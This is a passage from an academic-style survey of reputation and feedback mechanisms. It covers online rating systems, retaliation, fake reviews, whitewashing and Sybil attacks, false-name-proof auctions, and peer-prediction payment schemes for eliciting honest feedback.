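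Ten centres in one city are a small sample, but Tor Helge Holmås and colleagues (2010) found a similar result in a larger setting. They studied Norwegian local authorities that were slow to find long-term care places for hospital patients who were ready to leave. Patients stayed in hospital longer where the authorities faced fines for the delay. But a small charge can also work. When Ireland introduced a 15-cent tax on plastic shopping bags in 2002, after a campaign explaining the damage the bags did, shoppers cut their use by about 90%. A designer who adds a fine needs to know what already restrains people, and to make clear whether the fine is a punishment for wrongdoing or just a price.

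## Rating systems and false identities, from 2000

Online marketplaces faced the medieval merchants' problem on a much larger scale. On eBay, which opened in 1995, a buyer sent money to a stranger and hoped the goods would arrive as described. The company asked buyers and sellers to rate each other after each sale and published the ratings, so a seller who cheated one customer had a worse record when dealing with later ones.

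Unlike gossip, a rating system has an operator who decides who may rate whom, what the public sees, how long a rating counts and what record a newcomer starts with. The operator usually cannot check whether a rating is honest or whether two accounts belong to the same person.

### How ratings discipline a seller

Dellarocas (2003), in *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, analysed a seller who takes payment before deciding whether to make an effort. Suppose effort costs the seller 1, and a sound product is worth 20 to buyers and a faulty one nothing. The product is faulty 10% of the time if the seller makes the effort and 60% of the time otherwise. Buyers bid against one another, so the price equals what they expect the product to be worth. The site shows only the seller's latest rating, and δ is 0.8.

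The gain from shirking and the error rates are the same as in the earlier example, where buyers exclude a seller after bad signals, so a bad rating must again cost the seller 2 in today's terms, or 2.5 at the next sale. Buyers pay 18 after a good rating, so they must pay 15.5 after a bad one. They will pay less only if they expect worse service, and in the best equilibrium a seller with a bad rating does make the effort only three times in four. The seller is willing to shirk sometimes because the saving exactly offsets the risk of another bad rating.

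Undeserved bad ratings also make an honest seller lose an average of 0.2 per sale, the same as in that example. Dellarocas proved that the site could not reduce this loss by publishing the seller's entire history.

To see why, suppose the site shows ten ratings, and each new one replaces one of the ten at random. A bad rating then stays for ten sales on average, and each bad rating on display needs to lower the price by only 0.7. With later sales discounted, these smaller losses add up to the same 2.5. The seller's incentive depends only on that total, and an honest seller gets bad ratings just as often as before, so its average loss doesn't change.

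A longer record also requires a more valuable product. A seller with ten bad ratings must receive 7 less than one with a clean record. The price can fall by at most half the value of a sound product, which happens when buyers expect no effort, so that value must be at least 14. With a single rating, a value of 5 is enough. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* (Dellarocas, 2005) shows that these results also hold approximately when several sellers compete for many buyers.

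The argument assumes that buyers know the seller's costs and abilities, so the record only has to give the seller an incentive. If some sellers are more competent than others, buyers also need to find out which ones, and a longer history can help.

The operator must also decide how to treat unrated sales. Suppose half of all buyers leave no rating, whether or not they are satisfied. If the site counts silence as praise, an honest seller gets a bad rating 5% of the time and a shirker 30%. The penalty for each bad rating must then double, but an honest seller gets half as many, so its average loss stays at 0.2 per sale. If the site counts silence as a complaint, the two rates become 55% and 80%, and the honest seller's average loss rises to 2.2. Dellarocas therefore recommends counting silence as praise. eBay ignored unrated sales, which works equally well only if satisfied and dissatisfied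 buyers are equally likely to respond.

Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser studied a sample of 36,233 eBay sales and found that fewer than 1% of buyers' ratings were negative or neutral. Dellarocas saw this as a sign that the system worked. If honest sellers disappoint one buyer in a hundred and half of all buyers leave ratings, his model predicts that just under 1% of ratings will be negative. But the percentage would be the same if unhappy buyers were afraid to complain.

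### Retaliation

Buyers had reason to fear retaliation, because eBay published each rating immediately and a seller could wait for the buyer's rating and respond in kind. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined about 700,000 sales from 2006 and 2007. The correlation between the two sides' ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. If they had rated independently, it should have been about the same in either order. When both sides left bad ratings, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who answered one negative rating with another typically did so within a day.

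Retaliation accounted for less than 1.2% of the cases in which both sides left ratings, but it would also be rare if fear of it kept buyers from complaining. Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Charles Wood estimated in 2008, partly from the pattern of missing ratings, that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of sales. A complaint mainly helps later customers, while the buyer who makes it bears the retaliation alone, much like someone who punishes a free rider and then faces revenge. A bad rating could also hurt buyers who later wanted to sell, because eBay combined the ratings people earned as buyers and sellers into one score.

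Reciprocity also encouraged buyers to record successful sales, because many sellers offered a good rating in exchange for one. Bolton and colleagues therefore looked for a redesign that would prevent retaliation without discouraging people from leaving ratings.

They considered two options. A blind system would hide both ratings until each side had submitted one or the deadline had passed. RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, adopted one in 2005, and the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. But a seller who expects a complaint can delay its publication by not leaving a rating, and keep cheating other buyers in the meantime. The other option was to keep the open ratings but let buyers add detailed scores that sellers could not answer.

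Bolton and colleagues compared both options with eBay's existing rules in a laboratory market. In each of 60 rounds, three people bid for a product, and the seller then chose what quality to deliver. Under the existing rules, the market achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. Detailed scores increased those gains by 27%. The blind system increased them by 16%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Ratings also became better guides to quality. A seller with a score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality under the existing rules, but about 80% under either alternative.

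eBay introduced detailed seller ratings in spring 2007 and showed only averages, so sellers could not tell who had given which score. Some buyers used them to complain in secret. Among those who gave the lowest detailed scores, about 15% gave the seller a positive open rating. Sellers retaliated against only 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 47% of those who combined the lowest scores with a negative open rating. In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative or neutral ratings for buyers.

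Airbnb, a site for renting homes, chose to reveal reviews simultaneously. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) reports an experiment in which the site hid some reviews until both guest and host had submitted theirs or time had run out. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that the share of guests who left one-star ratings fell by 31%, and attributes the drop to less retaliation. Guests wrote reviews with negative text 12% more often, and hosts 17% more often. People also reviewed sooner, because they had to submit a review to see the other side's. Fradkin and colleagues found that guests became 39% more likely to respond within a day of the host's review, and hosts 74% more likely to respond within a day of the guest's.

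But the change did not help guests avoid poor listings. The share of five-star ratings fell only from 74% to 73%, which may have been too little to affect guests' choices. Negative ratings were much more common in the laboratory market, so the redesign had more to improve there.

Airbnb also tried offering a $25 coupon to guests who had not yet left a review. Holtz and Fradkin report that the offer raised review rates by 70% and lowered the share of five-star ratings by eight percentage points, so the guests who usually stay silent seem to have had worse experiences. However, Platform Papers' *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* explains that these extra reviews did not improve market outcomes either. (Paying for a review does not by itself make it honest, a problem that peer prediction tries to solve.)

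Raters may also be too generous even without any threat. On Upwork, a freelance marketplace, average ratings rose steadily from 2005, and by 2014 more than 80% were between 4.75 and 5 stars. Holtz and Fradkin explain that clients felt bad about harming a freelancer's prospects. As ratings rose, a good rating began to look bad, which made clients even more reluctant to give one. Private feedback, which could not harm the freelancer in the same way, did not show this pattern.

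### Promotional and purchased reviews

Sellers can also write reviews themselves. Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier (2014) compared reviews of the same American hotels on two travel sites. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked through it, so a fake review there cost at least the price of a room. The researchers expected small independent owners to cheat more than large chains, which have more to lose from a scandal.

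They estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. A typical hotel had about 120 reviews. A hotel next to such an independent hotel had about six more fake negative reviews than one with no close neighbour. The estimates are indirect because the researchers compared patterns across the two sites and did not identify individual fakes.

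Requiring a purchase does little to prevent fake reviews if the seller refunds it. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio (2022) monitored private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruited people to buy a product, leave a five-star review and collect a refund. They tracked about 1,500 products, whose ratings and sales rose while the sellers were recruiting. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but usually only after several months. Once a seller stopped buying reviews, the product's average rating fell and its share of one-star reviews rose, especially if the product was new. The researchers concluded that most of the sellers were promoting poor products rather than helping good ones get noticed.

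Language models have made fake reviews almost free to write. In experiments by Weiyao Meng and colleagues (2025), people could tell real product reviews from machine-written ones only 50.8% of the time, barely better than guessing, and language models did no better. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, classified about 3% of nearly 30,000 reviews of best-selling Amazon products as machine-written in 2025. Of these, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the others. These figures depend on the company's own detector. They also don't measure fraud, because an honest customer may use a chatbot to write a review. More than 90% of the reviews it flagged carried Amazon's "verified purchase" label, so they came either from real customers or from people who bought the product in order to review it.

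Operators can learn less from the wording of a review than they once could, but they can still check who bought the product, how the buyer paid, and whether the same accounts keep reviewing the same sellers.

### Whitewashing

An agent can escape a bad record by abandoning its identity and returning under a new one, which is called whitewashing. If newcomers start with a clean record and accounts are free, sellers in Dellarocas's model always cheat, because they can replace an account as soon as it receives a bad rating. Buyers expect this and offer low prices to everyone. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, predicts that eBay sellers with worse records are more likely to leave and possibly re-enter under a new identity. It also predicts that better sellers have more to gain from building a good record as buyers before they start selling.

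Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick (2001) studied this problem in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. One remedy is an entry fee. In the running example with δ = 0.8, suppose agents trust anyone who has paid a fee f to join, and treat a known cheat as an outcast. An agent that defects gains 1 now, but must pay f for a new identity next round if the game continues. That costs it 0.8f on average, so the fee must satisfy

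0.8f ≥ 1, or f ≥ 1.25.

If the fee is high enough, nobody cheats, so only honest newcomers pay it. An agent that is always honest expects to earn 10 over its lifetime and pays 1.25 of that as the fee. The operator can return the fees by dividing them equally among all members each round. If a fifth of the members are new each round, each member receives 0.25 per round and expects to recover the full 1.25 over five rounds. The fee still deters whitewashing, because a cheat receives the same share whether it keeps its identity or buys a new one.

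The fee can keep out honest agents who come for a single round while still admitting those who plan to defect. Suppose an agent can earn 1 elsewhere and the operator keeps the fee. An honest visitor would earn 2 by joining, which leaves only 0.75 after the fee, so it stays away. A visitor who plans to defect and leave would earn 3, which leaves 1.75, so it joins. If the operator can tell who defected, a deposit works better. Each agent gets its deposit back when it leaves, unless it has defected. A deposit of 1 is enough to remove the gain from defecting, even in an agent's last round, and honest agents lose only the use of the money until they leave.

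Without a fee, agents can make newcomers earn trust. In Friedman and Resnick's "pay your dues" equilibrium, established members defect against newcomers, who are expected to cooperate anyway. A newcomer that meets an established member gets 0 instead of 2. If an agent will meet an established member after rejoining, cheating lowers its next-round payoff by an average of 1.6, more than the 1 it gains. But each meeting between a newcomer and an established member produces a total of 3 instead of 4. Friedman and Resnick proved that if agents occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium in a large population with free identities can support significantly more cooperation than this one.

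Dellarocas's remedy is to start every newcomer with the worst possible record. In the earlier example, newcomers lose 2.5 on a site that shows only the latest rating, because they start with one bad rating, and 25 on a site that shows ten, because they start with ten. A short record is therefore strictly better when identities are free. Dellarocas also proved that publishing a seller's full history cannot improve on showing one rating. If ratings were perfectly accurate, the newcomer's loss would fall from 2.5 to 1.25, the same as the entry fee.

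If agents could not replace their identities, newcomers would not have to pay at all, and others could trust them from the start, because a defector would lose its good reputation permanently. Friedman and Resnick proposed that an authority should give each person exactly one pseudonym for each marketplace, using encryption that prevents the authority from knowing who holds which pseudonym. People could then keep their names private without being able to start again. However, an agent whose bad record came from bad luck could not start again either. The authority must also recognise anyone who applies twice. It can check a person's passport, but software agents have no obvious equivalent.

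### Sybil attacks

An agent can also use several identities at once instead of replacing one. John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, called this a Sybil attack in 2002, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. The agent can use its false identities to praise itself, criticise its rivals or outvote everyone else.

Douceur asked whether members of a network could detect the attack without an authority to check identities. They could ask every identity to solve a puzzle that occupies a whole computer for one minute. An attacker could then answer for only one identity per computer, but someone with a hundred computers could still answer for a hundred identities. The members would also have to issue all the puzzles at the same time, or one computer could solve them in turn. Douceur concluded that such attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic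 assumptions about members' resources and coordination.

A reputation system might still limit what false identities can achieve. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman (2005) represented ratings as a network in which each link shows how much one agent trusts another. A reputation function turns this network into a score for each agent. They called a function symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on the agents' names. The basic version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, is symmetric.

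Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function can be Sybil-proof unless it ranks everyone equally. Suppose agent X has a low score and agent W has the highest. X creates one false identity for each agent in the network, and has these identities rate one another exactly as the real agents do. The two networks are now identical, so a symmetric function must give W's copy, which X controls, the same score as W.

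A function can avoid this problem by starting from an agent already known to be trustworthy. One such function treats trust as water flowing through pipes. Suppose a trusted agent T trusts A up to 5 and B up to 3, while A trusts X up to 2 and B trusts X up to 4. At most 2 can reach X through A, and at most 3 through B because T trusts B only up to 3, so X's score is 5. If X creates a thousand false identities that trust one another without limit, trust can still reach them only through the links from A and B to X, so none can score more than 5.

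X might still improve its ranking by lowering someone else's score. If some of W's trust comes through X, X can cut it off and perhaps overtake W. To prevent this, Cheng and Friedman considered functions that count only the strongest single chain of trust. A chain that passes through X cannot give W a higher score than X has, so if W ranks above X, its score must come from a chain that X isn't part of. But these functions ignore any support an agent has beyond its strongest chain. Any function that starts from T also gives a score of 0 to an honest newcomer with no connection to T.

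Even if each identity's score is limited, one member can still create many identities. In the example, all thousand could score 5. This is a problem when scores earn privileges, as in file-sharing networks where members who upload files earn the right to download them. Suppose X uploads one file to A, then claims that its false identity Y has uploaded files to X. If A trusts anyone X vouches for, Y can download from A. When A stops serving Y, X can vouch for another false identity, and by repeating this get unlimited downloads for a single upload.

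Sven Seuken and David Parkes (2014) studied networks where members can't verify reports about work done for others. They proved that no system can prevent attacks with unlimited gains if trust passes strongly from one member to the next. They also designed a system that prevents such attacks by passing on less trust, though honest members then get less credit from strangers for work they did for others. Alexander Stannat and colleagues (2021) found that the impossibility result no longer holds under a more rigorous definition of the gain from an attack, and identified conditions sufficient to prevent such attacks.

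Another solution is to hold members liable for those they recommend. In a credit network, agents extend each other limited credit, and anything Y takes from A through X uses up the credit A has given X, so X gains nothing by inventing Y. But A needs some reason to give X credit.

### False names and truthful payments

False identities also defeat the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, which makes honesty a dominant strategy only if each agent has a single identity. Suppose a project is worth +40 to one agent and −50 to another. Its net value is −10, so the rule rejects it when both are honest. The first agent could get it accepted by claiming more than 50, but would then have to pay 50 for the harm to the other.

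If the first agent instead poses as two agents who each report +60, it can carry out the joint exaggeration described earlier without an accomplice. The reported total is +70, and removing either report would still leave +10, so neither identity is pivotal or pays anything. The first agent gains 40 and the other agent loses 50.

Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara (2004) studied this attack in auctions of several goods. Suppose one bidder values the first of two plots of land at 6 and the second at 5, while a rival wants both or neither and values the pair at 8. If the first bidder is honest, it wins both plots and pays 8. If it uses one name to bid 6 for the first plot and another to bid 5 for the second, it still wins both. Without the first name's bid, the rival would win the pair, which it values at 8. With that bid, the only other winner is the second name, which bid 5, so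 the first name pays the difference of 3. By the same reasoning, the second name pays 2, so the bidder pays 5 in total instead of 8.

A mechanism is false-name-proof if each agent does best by being honest and using only one identity. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no false-name-proof auction that lets bidders stay out can always give the goods to those who value them most. The VCG rule is false-name-proof when the amount a bidder adds to the total value never rises as other bidders join. The two plots violate this condition, because a bid of 6 for the first plot adds nothing to the total when the rival is the only other bidder, but adds 3 when someone else also bids 5 for the second plot.

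A simple false-name-proof mechanism sells everything as one lot to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. The bidder who wants both plots then pays 8 however many names it uses. But if two people each want one plot, and value them at 6 and 5, neither can outbid the rival for the whole lot. The rival gets land it values at 8, although the other two value it at 11 in total. The seller can't distinguish these two people from one bidder with two names, so if she gave them the plots at the low VCG prices, a single bidder could get the same prices by using two names.

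Yokoo and colleagues also designed a more flexible auction with a minimum price for each good. Roughly, the seller splits the lot only if nobody will pay the combined minimum for all of it. If the minimum is 5 per plot, a bidder must pay at least 10 to get both, whether it uses one name or two. Two people who each value one plot at 6 can now buy one each if nobody will pay 10 for the pair. But if they each value a plot at only 4, the land stays unsold even if the seller has no use for it.

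A designer who can't use payments has even fewer ways to deal with free identities. In 2008, Vincent Conitzer studied choices between two options where people can vote any number of times. He showed that the most responsive rule that gives them no reason to vote more than once is to follow a unanimous vote and otherwise toss a coin, even when the vote is 99 to 1.

A charge for each identity can restore some of these options, but it must be at least as large as the gain from an extra identity. In the prisoner's dilemma, a charge of 1.25 is enough to deter whitewashing. In the joint project, an agent gains 40 by inventing a second name, so the charge would have to be at least 40 to deter the attack.

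## Paying for truthful feedback, from 2004

Ratings, gossip and court records can discipline a seller only if the people behind them tell the truth. No one but the customer knows whether she enjoyed a meal. She may have a reason to lie, such as a refund for a five-star review, and writing an honest review takes effort and mostly benefits strangers. A flat fee brings in more reviews, as Airbnb's coupons did, but reviewers earn just as much for lying. A designer who wants honest reviews needs a payment rule that favours them, even though she never learns the truth.

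### Scoring a forecast

Paying for honesty is easier when the truth can be checked later, as it can with the weather. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain. If her pay equals the probability she gave to whatever happens, she expects 0.58 from an honest forecast (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) but 0.7 from declaring that rain is certain, so she exaggerates.

The logarithmic rule removes this temptation by paying the natural logarithm of that probability. If she believes the chance of rain is q and announces p, she expects

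q · log p + (1 − q) · log(1 − p),

which is highest when p = q. With q at 0.7, an honest forecast earns −0.61 on average and a claim of 90% earns −0.76. A payment rule under which honest forecasts earn the most on average is called a proper scoring rule. The negative numbers don't matter, because the designer can add the same amount to every payment, or multiply them all by the same positive number, without changing which forecast is best.

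### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) applied scoring rules to opinions that nobody can check. Each user says only whether she liked the product, without stating any probabilities. The system works out what someone with that opinion should expect another user to report, then scores this forecast against the other user's actual report.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a user likes a good one with probability 0.85 and a bad one with probability 0.45. A user who likes the product becomes more confident that it is good and, by Bayes' rule, expects another user to like it with probability 0.71. For a user who dislikes it, that probability is 0.54. The logarithmic rule then gives these payments.

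| | Other user reports "liked" | Other user reports "disliked" |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports "liked"** | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| **Reports "disliked"** | −0.62 | −0.77 |

Honesty is an equilibrium because each user expects a higher payoff from telling the truth if the other user does too. Someone who liked the product expects −0.60 from honesty and −0.67 from lying. Someone who disliked it expects −0.69 from honesty and −0.76 from lying, even though she thinks the other user probably liked it.

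These margins are small, so the designer may have to scale the payments up. She must multiply them by about 15.5 to outweigh a $1 bribe for lying, and by about 42 if trying the product takes effort worth $1. The factor of 42 is needed because a user who never tries the product can say "liked" and expect −0.66, only slightly less than the −0.63 averaged by a user who tries it and reports honestly.

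*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) shows how to calculate the cheapest payments. In this example, the designer can make honesty $1 better than lying by paying $4.28 when two users both report "liked", $7.09 when both report "disliked", and nothing when they disagree. These payments average $3.13 per report. The logarithmic payments cost about $9.45 for the same margin, if the designer sets the lowest payment at zero.

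The designer can also raise this money from the users themselves. Charging a payment to a user whose report affects it would give that user a reason to change the report, so Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) balance the budget by charging it to someone else.

So far, the designer has to know how likely each opinion is. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, instead asks people to predict how others will answer, and gives high scores to answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. In the example, a user who disliked the product expects 46% of others to have disliked it too. Users who liked it predict only 29%, so she expects "disliked" to be more common than the average prediction. If she lied and said she liked it, she would expect her answer to be less common than predicted, because she expects 54% of others to have liked the product, while the average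 prediction would be between 54% and 71%.

*Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies users whose opinions vary by degree but who must choose one of two ratings. It finds that guarantees of honesty that assume only two possible experiences generally don't carry over to this case. With the logarithmic payments above, a user gains by reporting "liked" only if she thinks there is more than about a 63% chance that another user will report the same. Someone who liked the product only slightly might put that chance at 60%, and would then report that she disliked it.

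### When everyone gives the same answer

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is every user reporting "liked" regardless of their opinion. Each user then earns −0.34, compared with −0.60 or −0.69 under honest reporting. A user who switched to "disliked" would earn −0.62, so nobody gains by deviating. Users also don't need to try the product to report this way.

Jurca and Faltings showed in 2005 that if there are only two possible ratings, this problem affects every scheme that compares one report with one other. It is an equilibrium for all users to give the same answer every time, and for at least one of the two answers this pays more than honesty, because honest users sometimes disagree.

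Using more reports doesn't by itself prevent collusion. In one of Jurca and Faltings' examples, 80% of plumbers are good. A good plumber satisfies 90% of customers and a bad one 15%. If the designer has four reports on a plumber and wants honest reporting to earn 1 more than lying, the cheapest scheme pays a customer only when all four reports match. Their formula sets the payment at 3.27 for a negative report and 1.55 for a positive one, and honest customers average 1.15. But four customers who agree to complain regardless of the work get 3.27 each.

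Jurca and Faltings's remedy is to stop rewarding perfect agreement, since even good plumbers sometimes disappoint a customer. They pay for a report when exactly one of the other reports disagrees with it. In the example, a negative report earns 12.36 if exactly one of the other three is positive, and a positive report earns 6.29 if exactly two of the other three are positive. A report that contradicts all three others earns a tiny amount, and any other report earns nothing. If all four customers plan to report "good", none of them gets paid, and each would do slightly better by reporting "bad". Honesty is now the only equilibrium in which every customer follows the same fixed rule. The average cost per report rises from 1.15 to 1.82, and the scheme needs at least four reports.

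Customers who can agree on different roles can still collude by having three always report "good" and the fourth always report "bad". The three get 6.29 each. The fourth gets almost nothing, but would get nothing if it also reported "good". The fourth customer would prefer the honest equilibrium, so the plan is likely to fail unless the others share their gains. The designer can remove this equilibrium by giving the tiny payment for perfect agreement instead. Only three equilibria without randomisation then remain, one honest and two in which everyone gives the same answer for almost no money. If at least one of the four is certain to be honest, honesty is the only equilibrium left for the rest.

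Some kinds of collusion defeat every scheme. If all reporters can collude and pay one another, they will choose whichever set of reports pays the most in total and split the money. If they can talk after trying the product, each learns what the others will report. Its own experience then gives it no further information about its payment, so the same report is best whether or not it liked the product.

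The designer can do better when some reporters are honest. If up to half of them might collude but can't pay one another, she can usually set payments that make honesty each colluder's best choice, whatever the other colluders do. Jurca and Faltings found such payments in more than 95% of 5,000 randomly generated problems, and proved that none exist when more than half of the reporters collude. Protection was almost free against coalitions of less than a third of the reporters, but its cost rose exponentially beyond that.

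False identities are harder to deter because their owner cares only about their total earnings. In principle, one independent honest report is enough to deter them, even if a single agent writes all the others. The designer can set the payments so that the agent's total is a proper score for how well the number of positive reports it submits predicts the honest report. But these payments can be very large, and the cost again grows exponentially once the agent controls more than half of the reports.

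### Comparing answers across many products

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed another remedy in 2013, for users who rate many products. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) describes the version with two possible ratings. A user earns 1 if her rating of a product matches another user's rating of the same product, and loses 1 if it matches that user's rating of a different product.

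Someone who always reports "liked" earns nothing on average, because she is as likely to match a rating of a different product as a rating of the same one. In the running example, two honest users agree 62.5% of the time about the same product and 54.5% of the time about different ones, so each earns 0.08 on average. The designer only has to know that users' opinions of the same product tend to agree, not these percentages.

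Victor Shnayder and colleagues extended the idea in 2016 to questions with more than two answers, by paying for pairs of answers that occur together more often than they would by chance. No other equilibrium of this mechanism pays more than honesty, according to *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025).

Users can still be paid just as much as for truthful reports if they all report "liked" for "disliked" and the reverse, because all the agreements and disagreements stay the same. Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck showed in 2019 that no peer prediction mechanism can rule this out without prior knowledge. The problem may be minor in practice. Feng and colleagues note that one further fact, such as whether users like most products, can show whether the ratings are reversed, and reversed ratings still contain all the information the designer needs.

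Users can do more damage by basing their ratings on something other than quality. Suppose half of all products come in red boxes, and users agree to report "liked" for those and "disliked" for the rest. Their reports on the same product always match, and their reports on different products match half the time, so each user earns 0.5 on average instead of 0.08. The theory excludes this plan by assuming that each user applies one fixed strategy, based only on her own experience, to every product.

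### A laboratory test

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, in which groups of people played a repeated game in real time. The players coordinated on uninformative equilibria rather than the honest one, even in versions where some of the uninformative equilibria did not exist or were undesirable. Removing a bad equilibrium in theory may therefore not be enough to lead people to the honest one.

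Without peer prediction, most players were consistently truthful. Gao and colleagues concluded that the payments may do harm when telling the truth takes about as much effort as behaving strategically. A designer should therefore find out how honest people already are before paying them to agree with each other. The case for peer prediction is stronger when honest reports take real effort or reporters have something to gain by lying.

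### Feedback that triggers a sanction

Peer prediction works for products because one user's experience is evidence about another's. But when ratings serve to punish cheating, the seller may decide separately how to treat each buyer, so a buyer who gets a broken item may learn nothing about what the next buyer will receive.

Witkowski (2010), in *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, worked out when payments can still produce honest feedback about such a seller. Suppose a buyer has a good experience 90% of the time if the seller makes an effort and 40% of the time if it cheats. If buyers know that the seller makes an effort half the time, each expects another buyer to have a good experience with probability 0.65, whatever her own experience was. A payment that makes her report a bad experience honestly would also make her report a bad experience after a good one, so no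 payment scheme can produce honest feedback in this case.

Witkowski proved that suitable payments exist exactly when buyers think the seller might be a type that always makes an effort, but aren't certain of it. If they put the chance at 20%, a buyer expects another to be satisfied with probability 0.71 after a good experience and 0.67 after a bad one. This difference is enough to make honesty an equilibrium, but making honesty better than lying by $1 requires payments that average at least $9.40 per report. If buyers put the chance at only 1%, that minimum rises to about $167.

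This is a serious limitation because reputations based on noisy evidence eventually fade. Payments can induce honest feedback as long as any doubt remains about the seller's type, but their cost rises without limit as the doubt disappears. The scheme also requires the designer to know how often the seller would cheat if feedback were honest, and it doesn't rule out other equilibria in which buyers lie.

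An alternative is to rely on repeat customers. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) gives the example of a delivery service that charges 1 for a pizza, which is worth 2 to the customer if it arrives hot and nothing if it arrives cold. The service can spend 0.8 to send the pizza at once with a courier who arrives on time 99% of the time. A local restaurant charges 1.2 for a pizza that is always hot.

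When a delivery is late, the service can admit it and refund the customer. If it doesn't, she can complain. The rating system cannot determine which of them is lying, so it fines the customer 0.01 and gives the service a bad rating.

In the best equilibrium, customers never need to complain. The service sends each courier immediately and refunds every late delivery, because a customer who received a cold pizza without a refund would go to the restaurant from then on. This works if the chance that the same customer orders again is above about 84%.

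In other equilibria, the service deliberately delivers some pizzas late and customers keep quiet to avoid the fine. But a customer gains 1 from a hot delivery, loses 1 from a cold one, and could have gained 0.8 at the restaurant, so she leaves if more than 10% of her pizzas are cold. At most 10% of the recorded ratings can therefore be false.

A customer can often get better service by earning a reputation for complaining. Suppose each bad rating costs a pizza delivery service 2.5 and the chance of another order is 95%. If the pizza service thinks 20% of customers always report honestly, it will knowingly deliver at most three cold pizzas to a customer who complains every time. If it thinks 40% do, it will deliver at most one, and the share of false ratings falls to well below 1%.

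A rival might instead pay a customer to complain about hot pizzas. The service knows they were hot, so it can identify her after one false complaint. It then makes no effort on her orders and refunds each one, which gives her no further chance to complain. However, she can start again under a new identity if identities are easy to get. She can also pass for an honest customer who sometimes complains by mistake, as long as she complains falsely about no more than 7.6% of her orders. Above that rate, the service would do better to stop making an effort on her orders.

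Sellers usually know their own quality best, so a designer could also ask them. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Perceptions and Truth*, study systems where users report on themselves and one another. Each user may want accurate information about the others, a good image for itself, or both. In some of these settings, no mechanism that users would willingly join produces fully accurate ratings, but simple rewards and punishments can still get them to take part and make the ratings more accurate.

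### Reporters that learn

Most of these guarantees assume that reporters understand the payments and start at the honest equilibrium. Feng and colleagues asked whether agents that learn from experience would reach it. In their model, two agents rate a stream of products under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments. Each agent earns 1 for matching the other's current rating and loses 1 for matching the other's previous one. An agent can report its opinion honestly, report the opposite, always report "liked" or always report "disliked", and it may change its strategy every round.

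They first proved that ratings need not be truthful even if both agents are no-regret learners, whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. This holds for any mechanism whose payments depend on a fixed number of recent rounds. For example, under the payments described above, suppose both agents report "liked" in odd rounds and "disliked" in even ones. They always match each other's current rating and never the previous one, so each earns the maximum of 1 per round and has no regret, but their ratings contain no information about the products.

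Feng and colleagues then proved that a narrower family of algorithms does converge. These algorithms keep a running total of what each of the four strategies would have earned against the other agent's reports, and favour those with higher totals. As one strategy's lead grows, the chance of choosing any other must fall to zero quickly enough. The family includes fixed-setting versions of two standard algorithms, multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader. With probability 1, the agents end up either both always being honest or both always reversing their opinions.

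The proof relies on a constant answer never being able to build up a lead. An agent that always reports "liked" gains 1 when the other agent reports "liked", but loses it again in the next round, so its total stays between −1 and 1. The totals for honesty and reversal always sum to zero, so at least one of them is not negative, and the agent keeps trying it. If both agents lean towards honesty, each makes honesty more profitable for the other, and the same is true of reversal. If they lean in opposite directions, both lose until one changes.

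The result applies to pairs of agents with two possible ratings, whose experiences are independent from one product to the next. It also requires that both kinds of agreement, where the two agents like a product or both dislike it, each be more likely than either kind of disagreement. The running example doesn't meet this condition, because two users both dislike a product 16% of the time, while the first likes it and the second doesn't 19% of the time.

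The condition on how quickly other choices must disappear was missing from the version published in 2022 and was added after Sergey Alexeev found the gap. Without it, the chance that the agents choose the common strategy still approaches 1, but they might never stop occasionally choosing something else. According to the revised paper, the original simulations used probabilities that violate the theorem's assumptions, so they don't confirm it.

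### Designers that learn

The designer may have to learn as well. Han and colleagues study a designer who starts with no knowledge of how different agents' observations are related. In peer prediction, payments based on wrong probabilities can make lying profitable, and the lies then corrupt the data the designer hopes to learn from. Such ignorance would do little damage in a second-price auction, where bidders have reason to be honest even if the seller sets a poor minimum price.

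In each round of their mechanism, the designer therefore estimates how the agents' observations are related and considers a range of possibilities around that estimate. She then chooses the lowest payments that would make honesty the agents' best strategy under all of them. As reports accumulate, the range shrinks and she can pay less.

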